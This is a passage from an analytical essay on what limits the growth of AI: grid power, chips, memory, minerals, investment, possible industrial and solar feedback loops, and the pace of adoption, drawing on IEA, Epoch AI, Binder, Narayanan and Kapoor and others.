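Manufacturers could shorten these waits by building more factories, but a new factory loses money if orders stop coming, so most plan modest expansions of their existing plants. The waits therefore depend on how long manufacturers expect the AI boom to last, as well as how fast they can build.

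Data centres could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power at the busiest times. Grid operators plan for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without major expansion if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption. That is more than half of the growth the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. The study did not check whether local power lines could carry the load, so the real figure is probably lower.

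### Can data centres generate their own power?

A company that cannot wait for the grid can install gas turbines next to its data centre, as xAI did for Colossus 2. This is attractive because expensive chips earn nothing while they wait for power, and energy equipment accounts for only about 20% of the investment associated with data centres. Even if that equipment cost twice as much, the total would rise by only about a fifth.

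But a data centre that is off the grid needs spare generators, because it can't draw on other power stations when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre they supply, so a one-gigawatt site would need up to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. The turbines for these generators are scarce, and worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, mostly for reasons other than data centres.

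Companies have planned far more on-site power than they are building. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas projects for American data centres. In another IEA count, which was not limited to gas, 70 gigawatts were proposed but only 5.6 were under construction. Tom's Hardware later reported about 180 gigawatts planned or under construction in the United States, most of which seems to be only planned. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. That would help a few companies a great deal, but most new data centres would still depend on the grid.

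### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until regulators had audited them. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). That total was more than five times the state's record demand. If used continuously for a year, it would about equal the annual electricity consumption of the whole United States.

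The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first group study of large projects and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more. The energy research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). Developers might avoid the order by building in any of about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or at sites that make all their own power (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

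Many of the requests were speculative. Developers often apply for more power than they will use, or apply in several places before choosing one. In September, ERCOT placed 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top tier and 127.9 in a second tier, and left 302.2 out of the study (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). The queue is therefore poor evidence of how much electricity AI needs, or that AI is about to overwhelm the grid, because it probably includes many data centres that nobody will build.

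Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Regulators resumed issuing them in November, and some news outlets wrongly reported that the whole freeze was over. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving connections. Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. In early December ERCOT was still finishing its audit, which it planned to present on 17 December. It had asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

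A pause like this delays growth without lowering the level it can eventually reach. If electricity for AI grows by 25% a year, a four-month worldwide halt would leave supply about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. A halt in one state matters less, because developers can build elsewhere. A long moratorium that many states and countries copied would have a larger effect, but the limit would be political rather than physical.

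### The machines that print chips

Chip factories print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. For the finest patterns, they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can supply. ASML sold 53 machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024.

Old machines keep working, so even a constant supply of new ones lets factories make more chips every year. Suppose that ASML sells m machines a year, that each machine can print c chips a year, and that nothing wears out. Starting from zero, the total number of chips after t years is

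½mct².

The total number of chips never stops growing, but its growth rate after t years is 2/t, or 20% a year after ten years and 10% after twenty. For the number of chips to grow exponentially, ASML would have to make more machines each year than the last, or factories would have to get more from each machine. ASML sold roughly 250 EUV machines between 2018 and 2024. Another 44 would add about 17%, well below the growth in demand for AI chips.

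AI has grown faster than this partly by taking a larger share of the factories' output, much of which goes into phones and laptops. This shift can happen quickly, but it has to stop once AI uses all of the output. If AI chips take up a fifth of the most advanced wafers, for example, displacing every other product would increase their production at most fivefold.

ASML could probably make more machines if chipmakers ordered them. In 2022 it announced plans for the capacity to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, about twice what it sold in 2024. Chipmakers need two or three years to build a factory for the machines, and will order them only if they expect demand to last. The supply for the next year or two therefore depends largely on decisions chipmakers have already made.

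### Packaging and memory

An AI processor needs fast access to data. It gets this from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The manufacturer mounts these stacks right beside the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The IEA lists packaging and memory among the main bottlenecks for data centres, along with power equipment.

**Packaging** is the easier of these to expand, because it doesn't need the most advanced lithography. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors, said in 2024 that it would increase its capacity for the main packaging method by more than 60% a year until 2026. At that rate, capacity would quadruple in three years.

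**Memory** production is harder to expand. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, and Micron has said that making it uses about three times as much wafer capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Makers can convert production lines, but that leaves less memory for phones and computers. A shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027.

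With an existing design, a company cannot make up for missing memory by buying more processors, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is very low. Newer processors also need more memory. Nvidia's H100 had 80 gigabytes, and its successor, the B200, has more than twice as much. If memory supply doubled, Nvidia could not make twice as many B200s as it had made H100s, although each B200 would be far more powerful. Over several years, designers have some freedom to change how a chip stores data or write software that needs less memory.

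### Are the materials running out?

The United States Geological Survey (USGS) estimates each year how much of each mineral is produced and how much is left. Most of the figures below come from its *Mineral Commodity Summaries* for 2025 and refer to 2024. The germanium output figure is the agency's estimate for 2021.

| Material | Use in data centres and chips | Yearly output | Known supply | Where production is concentrated |
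|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | wiring, transformers | 23 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes of reserves | China refines about 44% |
| Gallium | power electronics, lasers | 760 tonnes | over 1 million tonnes in bauxite, less than a tenth of it recoverable | China, 99% |
| Germanium | optical fibre, some chips | about 140 tonnes | no world estimate | China, about two-thirds |
| Helium | cooling wafers, finding leaks | 180 million cubic metres | roughly 40 billion cubic metres | United States and Qatar, about 80% together |

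Copper reserves would last 43 years if use stayed constant, or about 28 years if it grew by 3% a year. But more than half a century ago, *The Limits to Growth* put the constant-use figure at only 36 years. Reserves have grown since then, though ore grades may continue to fall.

AI also needs only a small part of the world's copper. A widely used estimate, based on a Microsoft data centre in Chicago, is that a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At that rate, the 120 gigawatts that the IEA expects companies to add by 2030 would need about 3.2 million tonnes, or seven weeks of world mine output. New power lines would add to this. Copper could still become scarce in the next decade, because mines are slow to open. S&P Global found that mines that started production between 2020 and 2023 did so almost 18 years after discovery, on average. But data centre builders can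 afford to outbid most other buyers, so a shortage would probably hurt those other buyers first.

Gallium and germanium are by-products. Gallium comes from refining bauxite into aluminium, and germanium comes mostly from zinc ore and coal ash. Most bauxite refineries do not recover the gallium, and zinc producers recover as little as 3% of the germanium in their ore. Supply therefore depends on how many refineries have the right equipment, not on how much metal is in the ground. Only a tenth of the gallium in bauxite is recoverable, but that would last more than a century at the 2024 rate.

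Helium is the material most likely to run out, because once released it eventually escapes into space. At the present rate, known resources would last over 200 years, though much of that depends on people continuing to extract the natural gas that contains it. Chip factories can also capture and reuse helium. The supply at any given time is much less secure than the total resources suggest. When Qatar's neighbours closed their borders to it in 2017, both of its helium plants had to shut down temporarily.

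Quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth, yet chipmakers depend on a few mines for the purest kind. To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and tiny impurities in the crucible can ruin the silicon. Most of the quartz for these crucibles comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and halted production at both of its mining companies. One resumed production about two weeks later, and stockpiles covered the gap. A longer interruption would have been more serious, but manufacturers could still have purified quartz from elsewhere at a higher cost.

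### When governments cut off supply

China has used its control of refining to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, without any change in the amount of metal in the ground. It began requiring export licences for both metals in 2023, banned their export to the United States in December 2024, and in November 2025 suspended the ban for about a year as part of a trade truce.

Money helps less against an export ban than against an ordinary shortage. The world's yearly output of gallium is worth less than $1 billion, so AI companies could easily pay ten times the price, but that doesn't help if the seller isn't allowed to export. Buyers then have to use stockpiles, buy through other countries, find substitutes or pay for new refineries. Replacing a foreign supplier takes years even when the ore is at hand. The Greek company Metlen, for example, plans to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year,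 a small part of world output, by 2028.

A total ban might cost less than such dependence suggests. In 2024 the USGS estimated that if China stopped all exports of gallium and germanium, the American economy would lose about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of its output. But this estimate is for the whole economy, and a company that needs a particular component could be hit much harder.

Western governments have restricted China in the same way. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to send an EUV machine there, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. China has plenty of silicon, electricity and money, but it cannot buy the machines its factories need to make the best chips in large numbers. This may well be the most important limit on compute for Chinese AI companies, and it would exist even if resources were infinite.

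### Who will pay for it?

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected the figure to rise by 75% in 2026. By the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count.

AI companies earn much less than that. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Their combined revenue is less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. This overstates the gap, because data centres also serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, and the equipment lasts for several years. If it lasts five years on average, the 2026 investment costs $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. But the companies add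 a larger investment each year, so revenue has to keep growing very quickly to justify the spending.

The four companies together had revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2025. If their investment kept growing by 77% a year, the rate planned for 2026, and their revenue grew by 15% a year, investment would exceed revenue in 2029. Borrowing could cover the gap only temporarily. The IEA already considers data centres too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, and it warns that a change in investor sentiment would slow construction.

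The world as a whole could afford much more. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment by 2030, or less than 1% of world output a year. The limit on capital therefore depends on investors' expectations. If AI proves very profitable, they will supply more money, but if it disappoints them, construction could slow sharply even with plenty of copper, gas and silicon.

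A company that can't get new chips can also give its researchers more of the chips it already has. Most of the energy used for AI now goes into running models, not training them. If a company used 70% of its chips to serve customers and 30% for research, it could more than triple its research compute within days by turning the customers away. It would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, so it could not do this for long. But if its managers believed that a software explosion was months away, they might accept the loss, and the wait for electrical transformers would then not delay their research.

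### How an earlier forecast has fared

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, Epoch AI, August 2024) examined how large a training run would be possible by 2030 if companies wanted to keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
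|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 times |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | about 50,000 times |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | about 80,000 times |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | about 1 million times |

These are central estimates from very wide ranges. For chips, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalent processors might be available for one training run. They concluded that electricity would be the tightest limit but would still allow the trend to continue until 2030.

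Their account of the bottlenecks has held up well so far. They expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production, and the IEA named both as bottlenecks in 2026. They also expected single sites to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 had almost reached 1 gigawatt by 2026.

Training runs themselves are harder to judge against the forecast. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which almost exactly matches fourfold growth a year from GPT-4. But capabilities also improved for a year with little growth in training compute, as Ho observed, and companies now use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers. The forecast was about what would be possible, so a company that chose to train smaller models would not refute it.

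Electricity will be the main test. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would need about 6 gigawatts, after allowing for more efficient chips and longer training. To supply that from a single site by September 2030, the power capacity of the largest data centre would have to grow by about 59% a year, starting from that of Colossus 2. Growth could therefore slow considerably from its yearly doubling and still provide enough power for the run.

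## Could AI enlarge its own supply of energy and machines?

If AI could design better factories and direct robots to build them, its growth would help remove the obstacles to further growth. On this view, what limits AI over the next few decades will be how fast energy and machines can be supplied, and AI could speed up that supply.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

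| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | What the loop consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | about 3 months to train a new model | time on existing chips, electricity |
| Chip technology | research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | test wafers, factory time |
| Chip production | all the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining | years to build a factory | metals, land, energy, machines |

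Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had doubled about every 12 months. A better design would therefore take at least that long to be used in half of all chips, unless AI also speeds up the printing.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that doubling all research on computer hardware has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Anything above one doubling is enough for a loop to accelerate. They expect fewer doublings in future, because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are getting closer to their physical limits, but they still give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself.

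Davidson and colleagues give chip production 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots' design takes the loop above the threshold, unless the difficulty of extracting ores and other resources grows faster than the robots improve. The researchers call these numbers very rough and do not account for regulation or conflict.

A shortage of compute could stop the software loop without ruling out runaway progress. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, neither software nor chip research is enough to speed up AI progress. It continues at about its 2020–24 pace while robots expand industry, then accelerates until effective compute doubles within months.

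### How quickly could industry double?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect rapid industrial growth to start with human workers who take instructions from AI. They guess that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple what firms produce, and that people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The management figure comes from comparing average firms with very productive ones, and some of that difference may be due to better equipment, which advice alone cannot replace.

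Once robots can do all the work of making robots, industry could grow like a population. Davidson and Hadshar propose these doubling times:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American factories, whose buildings and equipment are worth about two years of the value they add | 2 years, or 1 year or less under AI management |
| A humanoid robot that earns a worker's wage | 5 months, or about 1 year after corrections |
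| Rats | 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies | days |

The animal examples are meant to suggest how fast growth could become with much better technology. They show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but a fruit fly eats ready-made sugar and protein, while robots would have to start from ore and sunlight. Some algae live on sunlight and double within hours, but they cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

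The estimate from wages has a different problem, because it ignores limits on how many robots factories can make. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock earns about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. But its owner can buy a second robot with that money only if a factory has spare capacity to make one.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by counting what industries physically need from one another. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. With a single industry, the principle is simple. If machines worth $2 produce $1 of additional machines a year, after replacing those that wear out, the stock grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.4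 years. For the whole economy, the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each industry's workers with purchases of robots and computing.
2. Assume that owners reinvest all output.
3. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together without any of them running short of inputs.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds that such an economy would double every 1.2 years if factories ran at the pace they could reach in an emergency, and every nine months if they never stopped. These figures account for higher mining costs and an average delay of six months for new buildings. If owners consumed part of the output, the doubling times would be about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need new workers, so people have less reason to build them.

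The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double after full automation. If half of all output is reinvested and construction adds a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. That is very fast for an economy, but far too slow to sustain a software explosion that runs short of chips after a few months.

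Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviewed Binder about the series. Someone who reposted the interview online commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to establish how likely one is. The criticism is fair because Binder assumes full automation. Binder replies that a few stubborn tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But this works only if all the workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful for a task such as polishing mirrors for chip-printing machines.

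### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Better robots and power stations also require research, and researchers have to test their designs in the physical world. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add this to the feedback equation by splitting research into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P. The growth rate of technology, A, is then

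α(C^0.7 P^0.3)^0.75 A^(−2.4),

where α is a constant. The exponent 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending, and 0.75 and 2.4 are the values of λ and β from the feedback equation.

If the supply of laboratories and technicians stayed fixed, AI would have to raise cognitive labour about 80-fold to make technology improve ten times as fast, compared with 22-fold if research needed only thinking. It would then have to keep adding cognitive labour to maintain that pace. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

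This result depends heavily on the formula. Multiplying C and P makes the elasticity of substitution exactly 1, so enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this value rather than estimate it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, unlimited thinking could make research only about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require an elasticity above about 0.72, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

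MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data and replace many tests with simulations. They also expect rapid progress in fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, to make up for slower progress elsewhere. That could raise the average rate of progress, but advances in mathematics don't make up for a shortage of physical equipment such as electrical transformers.

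Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which extra researchers help less and less. Ten million times as much research then makes progress only 13 times as fast, again before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that their case is no longer clear. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) likewise argue that "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back the others, limit the growth explosion, though they describe their draft as very preliminary.

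### How quickly can solar panels repay their energy?

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as people used to make it. If the payback time is T years, and people use all the panels' output to make more panels, capacity grows at a rate of at most 1/T. It therefore needs at least

T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69T years

to double. This is a rate limit, and it would apply even if the Earth had unlimited silicon and land.

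Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), from a German solar research institute, puts the energy payback time at about one year, depending on location. Solar capacity expanded using only the energy it generates therefore takes at least eight months to double, or 17 months if half of the output goes to other uses. In 2021 the institute estimated payback times of 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for one in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). These give minimum doubling times of just under four months and about a year.

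Published energy payback times for solar panels usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. Counting only the electricity gives a longer payback time. On that basis, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for an electricity industry that runs on today's large solar farms, including the energy its suppliers use. Such an industry could double in 13 months at best.

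Construction delays make the limit stricter, because manufacturers have to spend the energy before the panel produces any. If they spend it L years ahead, the maximum growth rate g satisfies

gT = e^(−gL).

With a payback time of one year, this gives:

| Delay before the panel starts working | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 20 months |
| 5 years | 2.6 years |

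However, manufacturers can make solar panels with energy from other sources. If a panel generates the energy used to make it within a year, making enough panels to supply every data centre in the world would take about as much energy as data centres use in a year, which is a small share of the world's electricity. Energy payback would seriously limit growth only once solar panels supplied a large share of all energy.

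Technology can also shorten the payback time. According to Fraunhofer ISE, manufacturers cut the silicon in a solar cell from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024. *Part 4* proposes a much more radical design in which robots would unroll a thin plastic film on the ground and replace it after a year. With batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used directly to build it. Allowing for factories and processing delays, but not for transport between sites, it could double in 16 days.

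Nobody has built such a system. It relies on a type of solar cell that companies do not yet make on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Expanding it to about 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, would exhaust today's reserves of caesium and iodine unless engineers changed the design or found new supplies.

Growth this fast would also spread design flaws before anyone discovered them. If the number of panels doubled every month and a flaw appeared only after six months of use, about 98% of the panels would be less than six months old when the first ones failed, and all of them would have the same flaw. Testing each design for longer would prevent this but slow growth.

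### Would data centres in space help?

In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites, starting with two prototypes by early 2027. Google says a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, mainly because it is almost always in sunlight. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

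An eightfold gain would cut a one-year energy payback time to about six weeks, but the launch also takes energy. A rocket roughly the scale of SpaceX's Starship might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites. If the satellites generate 100 watts per kilogram, they would need about two more months to produce as much energy as the fuel contained. Energy payback time therefore doesn't rule out the idea, and the satellites would not have to wait for a grid connection. But they would need the same scarce processors and memory as data centres on the ground.

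### Robots, mines and chip factories

Robots are still far from building industry by themselves. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and people bought them mainly for research or marketing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Binder replies that remote-controlled machines have long handled radioactive material and performed surgery, so robots mainly lack intelligent control, which AI could provide.

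Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. Building a new factory would take six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Each humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision gears called reducers, and the current supply is enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. They conclude manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories, so production could grow faster after the first few waves if robots helped build other robots.

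In Binder's calculation, mining limits growth less than the finite-resource argument suggests. He estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper, because the ore would be poorer. But mining makes up only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. If the ore contained less than roughly 0.1% copper, the energy needed to extract it might jump 100- to 1,000-fold, so substitution would become much more important.

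Opening new mines quickly may be harder than paying for them. Binder's six-month delay for structures is far shorter than the almost 18 years that recent copper mines needed. Robots could dig day and night, but permits would still depend on governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave permits out of their estimate of construction times, arguing that any country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. Binder similarly predicts that someone would grant permission.

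This reply works better for steel and solar panels than for advanced chips. A country that waives every permit may still be unable to buy an EUV machine. A commenter on *Part 1* thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the machinery that industry needs, but he said he had not investigated it in detail. *Part 4* also allows that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does. An economy could run many of its robots on older chips, but AI companies need large numbers of the best ones. Extra steel and electricity would not help them much if the supply of those chips grew no faster.

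## Do the social limits Ellul described slow AI?

In 1977 Ellul expected "a perceptible slowdown in the entire system" within thirty years, because people and institutions could not absorb new techniques fast enough. By 2007 the result was mixed. Some critics of AI forecasts now make a similar argument without relying on Ellul.

### Did technology slow down after 1977?

The peak speed of leading supercomputers grew at a faster rate after 1976 than in the years before. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform at most 160 million calculations a second. BlueGene/L, the fastest in 2007, could perform 596 trillion, about 3.7 million times as many. Peak speed therefore doubled every 17 months over that period, compared with about every 25 months between 1964 and 1976.

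Engineers did reach a limit on single processors around 2004, when they largely stopped raising clock speeds because the chips got too hot. But they could make processors small and cheap enough to use in huge numbers. The BlueGene/L supercomputer had roughly 213,000 processors, each only about 17 times as fast as the Cray-1.

Output per hour of work did slow down. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer compared the United States with western Europe in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008). These are approximate growth rates per year:

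| Period | United States | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1973–95 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1995–2006 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

Growth in output per hour in the United States recovered after 1995, when companies had learned to use computers, but fell again to about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At 1.5% a year, output per hour takes 47 years to double, compared with 14 years at 5%.

This is only weak support for Ellul. The slowdown began around 1973, four years before his book appeared, so he was partly describing something that had already happened. Oil prices had also quadrupled, and Europe had finished catching up after the war. We can't tell from the figures how much of the slowdown came from these causes and how much from the social curbs he had in mind.

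### Capability, use or output?

Ellul measured technical progress by how widely people use a technique, which neither record measures. Supercomputer speed measures capability, and productivity measures the value of what people produce. Ellul criticised François de Closets for treating a rise in national output as proof of technical progress, so he could hardly have treated slower growth in output as proof that progress had slowed.

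Judged by how widely people used new technology, Ellul's forecast did badly between 1977 and 2007. In 1977 very few people had a mobile phone, and it was usually built into a car. By 2007 there was about one mobile subscription for every two people in the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but adopted newer ones sooner. Ellul's argument that technique suffocates itself requires this delay to keep growing.

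A country can adopt a technology early and still use it little. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A country with a few thousand computers has adopted the computer, but most of its offices may still keep their records on paper.

Ellul's overall thesis is probably impossible to refute, because he allowed acceleration to move from machines to organisation, psychology and repair. The individual limits he described are easier to test. His claim that delays would grow has held up poorly, at least for the arrival of new technologies. His claim that training and reorganisation take years has held up much better, and it is the one that critics of fast AI forecasts have adopted.

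### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, over decades. A new capability has to pass through four stages, which Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrated with computer programming:

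| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| New methods | large language models |
| Products | a code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each user |

The last stage is the slowest because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factory electrification is the standard precedent. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had little effect on American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

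Safety concerns can slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, which Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

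This resembles Ellul's argument about hospitals that cannot keep up with medical research. But Ellul thought rapid invention would eventually choke the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim this. They also say that their thesis concerns what happens after invention, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of it. This makes the thesis hard to refute with evidence about capabilities, but evidence about use could still count against it.

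### The case for faster diffusion

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI systems automating AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can ask a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

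Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. This need not conflict with the figure for "clinical decisions", which can include looking up a drug interaction. But claims about rapid adoption depend heavily on the wording of the survey question.

There is a similar dispute about ChatGPT's early growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists its reaching 100 million users in about two months among the evidence for rapid diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these were curious early users, and that the number had only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up again, with OpenAI reporting 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October.

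AI might also remove some of these obstacles. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system can answer questions about how to use it, write the software that connects it to a company's records, and learn the company's procedures from its documents. This helps most with the need to train people, the limit for which Ellul had the best evidence. It helps less when a regulator has to approve a change or two departments disagree about who should control the system.

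*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI's effects will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is sound, since a much faster process could also begin with slow diffusion.

### How quickly are people adopting AI?

The answer depends on whether one measures AI use by people, firms or hours. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in about five. Anthropic sells AI, but it plausibly attributes this speed to people being able to use the technology by typing or speaking on devices they already own.

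People adopt AI fastest where they face few obstacles. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The students could try it for free and without anyone's approval.

Firms are adopting AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. If it followed a logistic curve through the same two data points, it would reach half in late 2029. Two data points are weak evidence for either projection, and the survey gives a small shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees.

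Hours of use were lower still. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each hour of assisted work about 25% more productive. At that rate, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by only 12.5%. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

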